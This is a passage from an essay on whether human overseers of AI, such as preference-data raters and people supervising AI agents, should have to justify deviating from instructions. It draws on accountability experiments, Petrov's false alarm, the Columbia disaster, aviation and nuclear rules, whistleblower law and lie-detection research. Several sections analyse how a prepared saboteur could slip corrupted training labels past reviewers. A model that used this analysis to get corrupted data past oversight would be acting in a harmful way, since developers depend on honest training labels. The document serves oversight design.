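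The equivalent for the fever medicine would be to have the rater copy the line that decided the choice. A rater who clicks at random would have to read the answers to find a suitable line, and would then gain little by choosing at random. The box for the copied line has to appear whichever answer the rater chooses, and before the label is final. If the software asks only after a label looks wrong, the rater can switch to A and move on. The software may not need to ask about every pair, though. Based on a small test on several platforms, Vliegendhart (2011) recommends free-text questions about particular items, in a pattern that workers cannot easily predict.

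### A reason as a commitment

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason also commits people, at least provisionally, to deciding later cases by the same rule. This is because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A rater who picks B without explanation has judged only one pair of answers, but one who picks B "because A's dose is dangerous" has said that a dangerous dose counts against any answer. The rater can still make an exception later, but then owes an explanation of what is different.

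Writing down a reason could improve a judgement before anyone sees it. Suppose the rater's first attempt is "B is safer". As a rule, that would favour any answer padded with pointless warnings, including many that the rater would normally mark down. Noticing this, the rater might narrow the reason to "A gives more than the maximum dose for the child's weight", or might realise that the original objection was only a dislike of blunt answers. Later labels can show whether the rater keeps to the narrower rule.

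Schauer was writing about law, where judges publish opinions and lawyers search them for inconsistencies. Raters have no similar body of precedent, and many won't remember what they wrote last week. Software could show them their earlier reasons when a similar pair comes up, which would preserve some of the effect without a human reviewer. If nobody makes the comparison, the commitment depends on the rater's own wish to be consistent. Commitment can also cause errors, because a rater who states a broad rule after seeing one odd case may then apply it to cases it doesn't fit.

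### Reasons written after the decision

The main objection to this position is that people who explain a decision they have already made tend to defend it instead of thinking about it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this with 325 people, who gave their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected to justify their views to another participant, whose politics they either knew or did not know. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the other half afterwards.

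Trained coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A flat statement that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1, while one that weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. The average scores were as follows.

| Expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
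| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability to an unknown audience made people's writing more complex when they wrote before taking a position and less complex when they wrote afterwards. Among people who answered to nobody, the order made no significant difference. All the accountable participants had learned before taking a position that they would be accountable, so advance notice was not enough to prevent self-defence in what they wrote afterwards.

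The experiment does not show that the people who wrote afterwards had made worse decisions. They may have thought carefully, marked the scale and then listed only the points on their side. The predictions about Robert's grades also show that more complex thinking is not necessarily more accurate. The result is better evidence of what a late justification contains than of how its author reached the decision.

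Several common ways of asking overseers for reasons are open to this objection. The clearest case is software that flags a submitted label and asks the rater to explain it, since the rater has already taken a position and now has reason to think it looks wrong. An override form at the end of a shift has the same defect, as does a report written after someone has shut down an agent. Late demands may also affect later work. Tetlock told Beck that people become more extreme and more rigid when they defend a decision they can't undo, so a rater who has just defended a misread dosing table may be slower to notice the mistake in the next one.

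Requiring overseers to write their reasons before the choice becomes final avoids much of the problem, provided they have not already decided. The software could show the text box before the two buttons, or ask for the main point in favour of each answer before accepting a label. When an emergency leaves no time to write first, a report written afterwards could still be a useful record of what happened, but the argument that writing reasons improves thinking gives little support for requiring one.

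### Saboteurs and unread warnings

Even a well-timed rule can be expected to improve only the work of people who are careless or confused. A confused rater who has to quote the instruction before choosing may discover that it does not say "more helpful". A careless clicker may find that honest work is now the faster way to earn the money. A saboteur has usually thought about the label already, and writing a sentence takes little effort compared with what they hope to gain. Committing to a stated rule doesn't constrain them much either if nobody compares their labels, because they can choose a respectable rule at the start and apply it only where it suits them. The rule could therefore substantially reduce error and low effort without identifying any saboteurs.

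Leaving reasons unread also wastes an honest objector's explanation. Having to explain may make that rater more certain that A's dose is dangerous, and the rater will choose B. But the developer will not learn from an unread explanation that the instruction rewards dangerous answers, and other raters will keep following it.

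## The case for letting overseers object first and explain later

Under both arguments so far, overseers who deviate must explain why, whether or not anyone judges the explanation. The opposing position lets them act first and explain afterwards, or only if someone asks. It is most plausible when the deviation is a stop or a refusal, such as halting an AI agent or declining to rate a pair of answers.

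Supporters argue that people often sense something is wrong before they can say what it is, and that waiting for them to find the words can do more harm than a needless stop. They also argue that a concern can be correct even if the person who raised it had a bad motive.

An accountant watching an AI agent pay a company's invoices might notice that one payment looks odd, but need ten minutes to work out that the supplier's bank details changed last week. If the software requires a reason before it will stop the agent, the money will be gone before the accountant can give one.

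Let *p* be the chance that the concern is correct, *D* the harm done while the overseer writes a reason and waits for a reply, and *C* the cost of a stop that turns out to be needless. Stopping first has the lower expected cost when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

If the payment is £50,000 and delaying a genuine one costs £100 in late fees, the accountant should stop the agent whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.2%. Acting on a 1-in-500 suspicion makes sense here, even though few reviewers would find it convincing. But if no harm can occur during the wait, *D* is zero and there is no reason to act before explaining. The calculation also assumes that payments which look odd to the accountant are fraudulent more often than others.

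### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of someone who rejected a machine's warning on incomplete evidence. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker near Moscow when satellites watching American missile bases reported one launch and then four more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and protocol required the duty officer to go by the computer readouts. Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

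Petrov did have reasons. He told the South China Morning Post (*No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*) that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single position. He told the BBC that radar operators had seen no missiles, though the protocol treated them only as a support service. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly.

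None of this proved that the alarm was false. Petrov told the Associated Press that he trusted the ground radar more than the satellites (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). But the radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so an empty screen in the first minutes was weak evidence. He put the odds at 50-50 in several interviews, and in a 2004 story in the Sun Journal he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. Odds of 50-50 fall short of a preponderance of the evidence, the standard Card borrows from the courts, so a reviewer applying it would have had to turn him down.

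Petrov gave conflicting accounts of why he reported the alarm as false. TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) quotes him as saying in 2015 that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. In a 2016 interview, which the American broadcaster GBH used in *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he described a gut feeling and a refusal to cause a war. But he told the Associated Press in September 2015 that he'd had no time for such thoughts and had only been deciding how far to trust the computer. Although interviews given decades later can't settle whether he acted on principle or on a technical judgment, his superiors didn't need to know, because the alarm was false either way.

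Petrov's trouble over paperwork is the part of his story closest to a justification rule. He told the BBC that he was officially reprimanded a few days later for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. In the Sun Journal interview, his offence was not filling in the log as events unfolded, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. The South China Morning Post also reports missing notes. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he recalled that the commander of the missile-defence forces praised him at first, and that investigators then pressed him about the log.

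Petrov thought his superiors could not reward him without admitting that the technology was faulty. But he denied that they had persecuted him, and although he received no further promotion, he went on commanding shifts in the bunker. All this comes from his own recollection. It shows at most that a duty to keep records during an emergency gives an embarrassed organisation something to hold against the person who acted, not that the army punished him for being right.

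Petrov's case is also weaker evidence for trusting hunches than its fame suggests. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. People remember Petrov partly because he turned out to be right, but an officer who dismissed a real attack at the same odds would have been equally justified. Green found that overrides typically come at the wrong times. Petrov's decision supports the narrower claim that someone may reasonably reject a warning without proof that it is false when wrongly accepting it could be catastrophic.

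Petrov also acted openly. The alert had gone to the General Staff automatically, as Russia Matters notes, and he told headquarters at once that he believed it was false. He owed them a full explanation, but they could check his judgement or overrule him before he gave it.

### Engineers who had to prove the shuttle unsafe

Petrov's superiors let his judgement stand that night, but NASA's managers did not defer to engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Columbia* in January 2003. During the launch on 16 January, a large piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the Department of Defense could have helped to take, but NASA never obtained any. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February,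 and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the engineers "had to prove unequivocally" that the flight was in danger before managers would try to get the pictures. Normally, somebody has to prove that a flight is safe. Reversing that burden was especially unfair here because the engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was.

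They already had some evidence. A mathematical model called Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate all the way through the wing's heat-resistant tiles. But engineers had calibrated Crater on debris no bigger than three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. The team discounted the prediction because the model usually overestimated damage. Nobody had shown whether the wing was sound, so the outcome depended on which side had to provide the proof.

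Team members told the Board they had not been more vocal because contradicting the accepted view of the mission's safety might expose them to ridicule from colleagues and managers. After the accident, managers insisted that any engineer with a safety concern had been obliged to tell them. The Board replied that leaders had a corresponding, perhaps greater, obligation to create ways for engineers to do so.

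*Columbia* is strong evidence against making an inspection wait until a reviewer is convinced, especially a reviewer with a schedule to keep. Under an equivalent rule, the rater in the fever-medicine example would have to prove that A's dose is dangerous before anyone would call a pharmacist. The case does not show that asking for a written sentence is harmful. The engineers wrote emails, kept logs and presented an analysis, and their own mistakes made the danger look smaller.

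### Rules that let people act before they explain

Some professions have rules that let people act first and explain later. In the United States, federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must then send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if the agency requests one.

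*Legal Briefing*, from the pilots' association AOPA, describes a separate rule, 91.123, for pilots who receive priority from air traffic control in an emergency. They have 48 hours to submit a detailed report if controllers ask for one. Under both rules, a pilot with smoke in the cockpit can turn back without first justifying the decision, but may have to explain it after landing.

Pilots are a favourable case for this rule, though, because they are licensed and well trained, and a pilot who deviates recklessly may die. On airliners, flight recorders also preserve evidence independent of the pilot's account. An anonymous rater has none of these safeguards, so the rule carries over better to trained staff who watch an AI agent through a system that logs everything the agent does.

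Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear power plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. The companion rule, 50.54(y), which is the subject of the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, requires a second person to approve the departure beforehand. At an operating plant, that person must be at least a licensed senior operator. The plant must tell the NRC of a departure from its technical specifications within an hour and submit a written report within 60 days.

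A nuclear operator needs permission, but a qualified colleague can give it aloud in seconds. The written account goes to someone else much later. An AI company could copy this arrangement for stops that might themselves do damage by keeping a senior person on call who can approve them immediately.

Under section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act, officials who doubt that an order is lawful must promptly tell their immediate superior. If the superior upholds the order and the doubts remain, they must go to the next superior up. If that superior also confirms the order, they must carry it out, but they are no longer personally responsible for its legality and can demand that the superior put the confirmation in writing. They must still refuse if the order violates human dignity, or if they can recognise that obeying would be a crime or a regulatory offence. In an emergency that leaves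 no time to consult the higher superior, they may have to obey at once and can ask for written confirmation immediately afterwards.

This procedure gives less freedom than the pilots' rule, because raising a doubt suspends the duty to obey only briefly. It also applies only to illegal orders, and many bad instructions to raters are legal. But it lets an official create a record without winning the argument, because whoever insists on the order has to sign it. A supervisor who had to confirm in writing that raters should prefer a table with a dangerous dose might well check the dose first. A saboteur would gain very little, since either the official obeys or a superior changes the order.

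### Why whistleblower law ignores motive

The rules for whistleblowers are the clearest legal expression of the third premise, that a concern can be right whatever the motive of the person raising it. *Emerging criminal and human rights issues related to whistleblowing* describes a recurring dispute over whether only people who act from conscience count as whistleblowers, or also those who report wrongdoing for selfish reasons such as money. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) takes the second view, saying in Recital 32 of its explanatory preamble that a person's motives should make no difference to whether they receive protection.

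The law instead requires whistleblowers to have reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, as eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains. This protects people who make an honest mistake but not those who knowingly report something false. The recital describes this requirement as the safeguard against malicious reports, so adding a test of motive would do little except exclude people who told the truth for the wrong reasons.

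A fraud harms the public just as much if the employee who reveals it wanted revenge. A motive test would also give employers an incentive to attack the whistleblower's character. Most people who report a colleague have some grievance by then, and few could be sure in advance that they could prove their motives were pure. Under the directive, an employer who penalises a whistleblower must prove that it had justified grounds.

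British law used to protect most whistleblowing disclosures only if workers made them in good faith. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling against a woman who had reasonably believed her allegations but made them mainly out of personal antagonism towards her manager. Parliament removed the condition in 2013, so motive no longer determines whether a disclosure is protected, though a tribunal can still reduce a worker's compensation by up to 25% for bad faith.

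The EU's AI Act applies the directive to people who report infringements of the Act. This would cover some overseers, but a rater who dislikes an instruction has usually not discovered an infringement. The reasoning is more useful to such a rater than the legal protection, because it supports checking A's dose no matter who reports it.

However, whistleblowers pass information to somebody who can investigate it, and the directive gives them no power to correct the company's accounts themselves. Their motive can be irrelevant because another person checks the claim before anything depends on it, whereas a rater who simply enters a different label skips that check.

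### Stopping an action and changing a label

Defenders of review will argue that letting people deviate freely protects saboteurs and lazy workers as well as objectors. How serious this problem is depends on what the overseer does.

A stop is hard to hide because the agent's work halts, somebody is waiting for the result, and the log records who pressed the button. If the stop was needless, the agent can usually resume, so a saboteur causes only a delay and draws attention to themselves. An overseer who repeatedly stopped the agent would soon stand out from colleagues doing similar work. Laziness is even less of a worry than sabotage, because clicking "approve" is easier than stopping the agent and facing questions.

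Stopping an agent can do serious damage. An agent that is moving a hospital's patient records to a new system may leave them unusable if someone interrupts it halfway, and stopping software that is blocking an intrusion helps the attacker. In such cases, *C* in the formula is large, and an overseer needs better grounds before acting. The designer can reduce *C* by building in points where the agent can pause safely. Where that is impossible, quick approval from a second person, as at nuclear plants, makes more sense than an unlimited right to stop the agent.

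Refusals need separate treatment because they can leave somebody without help. The anaesthesiologist who would not come to an emergency also declined to act, but the patient suffered the consequences. When a rater declines to judge a pair of answers, another rater can take it. The main risk is low effort, because if skipping a pair pays as much as rating it, raters can earn money fastest by skipping everything. A platform could allow a few unexplained refusals per shift at full pay and ask about any beyond that. A sincere rater who meets a whole batch of dangerous answers would exceed the allowance, but by then the platform should want to hear from them anyway.

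The objection does succeed when a rater silently changes a label, because this gives a saboteur what they want. The entry for B looks like any other, so nobody knows there is anything to explain, and the label may influence the model long after the rater has left.

The case for acting first is also much weaker for raters. Training on the labels typically happens days or weeks later, so *D* is close to zero and the rater can take time to find the right words. The third premise no longer helps either, because a correct concern does little good if the only record of it is a label of B in a database.

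A developer can give raters who object a better option than altering the label. Next to the buttons for A and B, the software could offer a third labelled "I object", with no text required. Pressing it would keep the pair out of the training data until someone had reviewed it. The rater would not have to endorse the overdose or defend a view in writing, and the reviewer would know which answers to check. A saboteur could use the button to delay labels, but not to corrupt them.

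Saboteurs could still do some harm by choosing which pairs to hold back. If they objected only when the safer answer was likely to be preferred, the remaining data would favour more dangerous answers. The developer would need other raters to judge the withheld pairs, without telling them who had objected.

A button that lets raters object without giving a reason works well in the fever medicine case, because a pharmacist who sees the two answers will soon find the problem. It works poorly for the rater who objects to answers that flatter lonely users, because a reviewer could study those answers closely and see nothing wrong. Someone would have to ask the rater to explain the objection, but the pair would already be on hold, so the rater could take until the next day to answer.

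## When a stated reason can tell objection from error, low effort and sabotage

The three positions on justification rules depend on different answers to three factual questions: whether stated reasons distinguish principled objections from errors, low effort and sabotage; how easily people can fake them; and how many real concerns go unreported because raising one means writing it up. If reasons do not distinguish these cases, boards that review them are a waste of money. If reasons are easy to fake, requiring them would also do less good when nobody reads them, because the requirement works partly by making lazy answers take more effort. And if having to write reasons keeps many honest overseers from objecting, the case for letting them object first and explain later is stronger.

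Economic theory partly answers whether stated reasons can tell these kinds of rater apart. A reviewer can learn about a rater from a sentence only if some kinds of rater are more likely to write it than others. If the objector, the careless clicker and the saboteur would all write that A's dose could kill a child, the reviewer learns nothing about which of them wrote it. Their sentences may differ because they want different things, because writing is harder for some of them, or because somebody can check what they write.

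### Reasons that cost nothing to give

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it takes no money or effort to send and nobody can check it. Such a message can still be informative, depending on what the sender wants. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* describe the two extremes. If sender and reader want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by leaving) in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is the other's loss, the reader does no better than by ignoring the message.

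The confused rater is close to the first extreme. This rater wants the developer to have good labels and has no motive to hide that they misremembered the instruction as "pick the more helpful answer". The saboteur is close to the second extreme, so a reviewer who knew who they were would disregard their stated reason. But the reviewer doesn't know which rater is the saboteur, so the saboteur benefits from the trust that honest raters have earned.

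Objectors often share the developer's aims but care more about some of them than the developer does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's reports only roughly what they know. In effect, the sender reveals a range that contains the true value, but not the value itself.

Suppose, for example, that a rater knows how dangerous an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer thinks every value equally likely. The developer wants the strength of its reaction to match that number, while the rater wants it 0.1 higher, and both mind large misses much more than small ones. If the developer believed the exact figures the rater reported, the rater would add 0.1 to each, so the developer can't take them at face value.

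The words "minor" and "serious" can still be informative if "minor" covers dangers from 0 to 0.3 and "serious" covers 0.3 to 1. The developer's best reactions are then the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A rater who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a reaction of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no rater gains by using the wrong word. With this much disagreement, some raters would gain by misreporting on any finer scale. If raters wanted a reaction 0.25 stronger than the developer does, even these two words would stop being informative.

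An objector who is known to worry more than the developer does can raise a believable alarm, but cannot convey precisely how bad the problem is.

### Reasons that cost effort, and reasons someone can check

Reasons can also help tell people apart if a good reason is harder for some to give than for others. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can identify able workers by their education even if it teaches them nothing, as long as able workers find it easier. Asking raters to copy the line that decided their choice works similarly, because it is harder for someone who clicks at random and hasn't read the answers. It doesn't help distinguish objectors from saboteurs, because both have read the answers.

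Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used the word "ordeals" for burdens whose only purpose is to deter people. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of benefit from a welfare payment and another would gain 10. If applying is a burden equal to 11 units for each of them, only the second is deterred. The first still applies, but gains only 89 units overall. Eyal and Herlitz give the example of requiring people to fill in forms to get health services.

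Nichols and Zeckhauser say that restrictions of this kind must burden impostors substantially more than the people they are meant to help. One of their examples shows that such restrictions can still harm some of those people. Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would pay for a little girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, though she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the requirement might still be efficient on average, because most seriously ill patients would rather be in hospital. A requirement to give written reasons can similarly burden an objector who has a sound worry but is bad at explaining it.

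Another reason ordeals suit overseers badly is that they sort people by how much they stand to gain. The clicker guesses to save a little effort, and a minute of writing cancels that saving. The saboteur may care enough to write for an hour. The honest objector often gains nothing personally, since the benefit goes to parents who would otherwise have used the dosing table. A long form may therefore drive off the objector before the saboteur.

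A rater's motives matter less if somebody can check the reason they give. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers can prove how good their product is but cannot forge the proof, buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Sellers of all but the worst products therefore have an incentive to disclose. A reviewer might likewise assume that a rater who left the reason box empty had no good reason.

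That assumption is reasonable for A's dose, which a pharmacist can check. It would be unfair to the rater who objects to answers that flatter lonely users, because this rater has no proof. A saboteur who cites a real overdose would pass both this check and Card's test of the evidence.

### An invented example with 1,000 deviations

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Odds compare how many cases there are of one kind with how many there are of another, so 90 objections and 10 acts of sabotage make odds of 9 to 1. When a reviewer accepts a justification, the odds change as follows:

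odds after acceptance = odds before × (pass rate of objections ÷ pass rate of the other kind).

The pass rate is the share of deviations of one kind whose justification the reviewer accepts. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of deviation | Number | Pass rate | Accepted | Share of all deviations | Share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 600 | 30% | 180 | 60% | 62% |
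| Low effort | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30% | 10% |
| Principled objection | 90 | 80% | 72 | 9% | 25% |
| Sabotage | 10 | 70% | 7 | 1% | 2.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 28.9% | 289 | 100% | 100% |

Objections pass eight times as often as low-effort deviations, so the odds of objection to low effort rise from 90:300 to 72:30. Objections pass only about 1.14 times as often as sabotage (80 to 70), so the odds of objection to sabotage rise only slightly, from 9:1 to 10.3:1.

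This reviewer is quite good, yet three-quarters of the accepted deviations are not objections. The accepted cases are still useful for finding problems to investigate, because they contain 72 of the 90 objections in less than a third of all cases. They would be a poor guide to which raters to trust, however. Sabotage makes up more than twice the share of accepted cases that it did of all cases, because any kind of deviation with a pass rate above the overall 28.9% becomes more common after review. The seven accepted cases of sabotage also now have a reviewer's approval. Meanwhile, 18 objections are among the 711 rejected cases, which may not be looked at again.

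Suppose low-effort reasons become as convincing as the reasons given for sabotage, perhaps because a language model writes them, and 70% of them pass review. The reviewer then accepts 469 deviations, and the share that are objections falls to 15%.

If the original pass rates hold but half the objectors stay silent and follow the instruction, the reviewer accepts 253 deviations, of which 36, or 14%, are objections.

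The two changes have almost the same effect on the share of objections, but the second is worse. If the fakes improve, all 72 objections are still there for a patient reviewer to find, but if objectors stay silent, 36 of them are missing and careful reading can't recover them. A developer who tracks only the share of accepted deviations that are principled objections could hardly tell these situations apart.

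### How well people recognise a lie

The pass rates in the example assume that reviewers can tell some false reasons from honest ones. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, though hardly any involve overseers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people without special training or aids judged whether strangers were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only about 48% of lies. The most accurate group in any of the studies reached 73%.

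People believed 61.3% of truths and 52.5% of lies, so by Bayes' rule, being believed multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about 1.17. The invented example assumes a similar factor, 1.14, for distinguishing objections from sabotage.

Suppose someone with this ability rereads the 72 objections and seven acts of sabotage that the reviewer accepted. They would wrongly suspect about 28 of the objectors and catch about three of the saboteurs. In a typical experiment, half the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the implications of that proportion. If sabotage is much rarer than lies were in those experiments, most of the people accused will be honest.

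The written format doesn't explain the poor results. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound, and people did worst with silent video. The experiment in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) also found no significant difference between formats. Participants who knew which features of speech go with honesty were slightly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies, so teaching reviewers about such features may not help them find saboteurs.

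*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.59 between judging someone deceptive and finding them incompetent. So an honest rater who writes an objection awkwardly in a second language could well seem less honest than a fluent saboteur.

Preparation also helps liars a little. In experiments that varied preparation time, judges were worse at telling lies from truths when both were planned than when both were unplanned, by 0.14 standard deviations. Judges did slightly better if they had already seen the speaker, getting 56% right compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

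### Checkable details

Reviewers might judge honesty better if they ignored their general impression and looked for one reliable sign. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this in nine studies. People who judged honesty however they liked did no better than chance, but accuracy ranged from 59% to 79% when people judged only how detailed a statement was.

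In the most successful test, four interviewers questioned 44 people and scored each account for detail from 0 to 10, treating six or more as truthful. This correctly classified 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, so a score of six or more from these interviewers would multiply the odds of honesty by about 2.8. Considering other signs as well as detail reduced accuracy. In the larger of two tests, people who considered several signs were right 59% of the time, compared with 66% for those who considered detail alone.

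The kind of detail in a stated reason may also help show whether it is honest. *Verbal Lie Detection* explains that liars tend to keep their stories simple, partly because every extra fact gives an investigator another lead. Truth tellers can therefore be expected to give more details that somebody could check, such as a card payment or a named witness. *The Verifiability Approach* (2021) combined 20 comparisons, covering 1,532 participants, and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. It found no such difference for uncheckable details.

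A second meta-analysis from the same year, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found a difference of 0.49. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. The difference was smaller when participants had an incentive to seem credible, and a rater with a bonus at stake has such an incentive.

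These results concern accounts of past events, such as where somebody went on campus. Verschuere and colleagues warn that their method has worked only when truth tellers remember an event and are willing and able to describe it, and that liars with more at stake may add details. A reason such as "A's dose is too high" describes an answer, and a liar can take that detail from the screen. A reviewer would do better to ask how the rater reached the decision, because the reply would have to describe an event. An honest rater might say that they noticed the figure in the second row, looked up the maximum for the child's weight and then reread B.

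Software can compare such an account with its logs, and such comparisons have worked much better than judging tone. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combined 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars contradicted outside evidence much more often than truth tellers did, by 1.38 standard deviations, and the difference was greater when interviewers revealed the evidence late or gradually. A reviewer should therefore first ask the rater what they did, and only then mention that the pair was on the screen for just three seconds.

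Asking the rater to explain again a week later would do little to expose a lie, since the same meta-analysis found that liars were as consistent across statements as truth tellers.

### False opinions

A principled objection is partly a claim about what the rater believes, so experiments on feigned opinions are more relevant here than experiments on false alibis. In *All mouth and trousers?*, Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2023) asked 110 people which protest actions were acceptable in response to an injustice. Half gave their real views, and the others pretended to accept only much milder action than they really did. Coders then read the transcripts without knowing who was lying.

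The truth tellers' reasons seemed more personal, clearer and more plausible. On a scale from 1 to 7, the coders rated the plausibility of their reasons 4.39 on average, compared with 3.19 for the liars' reasons. This large difference suggests that a board could catch some raters who invent a moral conviction on the spot.

However, the number of arguments people give for an opinion doesn't show whether they are lying about it. Across four experiments, truth tellers gave more arguments than liars in one, fewer in another, and about the same number in the other two. Mann and colleagues had also stopped counting details, which had not differed significantly between truth tellers and liars in their previous experiment and which they thought made less sense as a measure for opinions.

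Mann and colleagues also asked people to argue against the opinion they had just stated. They expected truth tellers to find this harder, as three earlier experiments had suggested, but the truth tellers again sounded more plausible than the liars. Mann and colleagues think they oversimplified the question. Or the people told to lie may simply have been less at ease throughout, in which case we could learn little from the ratings about someone used to pretending.

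Leal, Vrij and colleagues tested 171 people in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, published in January 2026. Their predictions held for eloquence and passion. Truth tellers showed more of both when defending their stated opinion, and the gap widened after participants watched somebody argue well for the same view. So a sample answer need not help liars more than honest people. The researchers note that liars often prepare for the questions they expect. A saboteur who knows that every deviation prompts the same request for a reason can fully prepare for it.

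### Why the prepared saboteur is the hardest to find

Errors should be the easiest to recognise, because a confused rater has nothing to hide and will often describe the mistake. Some errors will still go unrecognised, since people can sincerely misremember why they clicked.

Reviewers can also tell low effort from objection if writing a convincing reason takes more work than the rater saved, or if they can see from a log that the rater never opened the answers. The log is the safer basis for a rule because it doesn't depend on how easily people can produce a convincing text.

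None of these methods reliably separates a principled objection from prepared sabotage. A saboteur wants the reviewer's approval at least as much as an objector does and has read the answers just as carefully. Results from the experiments on lying also overstate how well these methods would work here, because the liars had to describe things they hadn't done or defend opinions they didn't hold. A saboteur who writes that A's dose could kill a child is stating a fact they believe. They are deceptive only about why they chose B, which the written reason can leave out.

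Saboteurs can also choose when to act, while objectors have to respond to whatever troubles them, including things they find hard to explain. A careful saboteur's reasons might therefore be accepted more often than an honest objector's. If 95% of them were accepted in the invented example, an accepted reason would lower the odds of objection to sabotage from 9:1 to 7.6:1, making it slight evidence against the person who gave it.

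A rater's other labels can be far better evidence than the stated reason. Suppose that, in pairs like the fever-medicine one, an honest objector picks the overdose one time in ten and a saboteur picks it half the time. Each time a rater picks the overdose, the odds of sabotage to objection are then multiplied by five. In the original example, those odds were 7:72 after acceptance, so two such choices would raise them to about 2.4:1 if they are independent. If a reader as accurate as those in Bond and DePaulo's studies decided that a reason sounded false, that would multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

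A saboteur who expects this check can pass it by always choosing the safer answer. But this limits what they can do, because their labels on these pairs would then have the same effect on the model as those of a sincere objector who follows the same rule.

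## What trials show about requiring written reasons

Several trials have compared people who had to justify their judgements with people who did not. Most measured whether the work improved. Few tested whether a reader could use the reasons to tell one kind of deviation from another, and nobody in these trials was trying to do damage. Some trials required a written reason for every judgement, while others required one only when a person went against a guideline or a machine's forecast, which makes deviating more work than complying.

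### A quoted passage with every judgement

The clearest evidence of better work comes from an experiment by Kutlu and colleagues, first reported in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016). Mechanical Turk workers rated web pages and had to quote from each page, whichever rating they chose. In a second version, workers gave only the rating. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 700 pages in both versions and compared them with the official judgements of trained assessors.

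| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single rater | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority among five raters | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement among raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced raters | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Accuracy here means correctly classifying a page as relevant or irrelevant. The excerpts were not used to calculate these figures, so the whole improvement came from asking raters to provide them. One rater who had to quote the page was nearly as accurate as five who did not have to.

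The two extra seconds are a little misleading because they apply to workers who had rated at least 20 pages. These workers were 8% of the workforce but did about half of the rating. Beginners took much longer, and they sped up more slowly when they had to find an excerpt. Kutlu and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues (2007), in which marking the supporting phrases in film reviews doubled the time trusted annotators needed. The extra time probably depends on how much people have to quote and how often they have done it before.

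A more serious doubt is that the excerpt may have changed only who did the work, not how they worked. Both versions paid 5 cents a page, and workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, so a careless worker could have seen the excerpt box and left for an easier task. Kutlu and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that some workers may have quit partway or rushed to keep their hourly earnings up.

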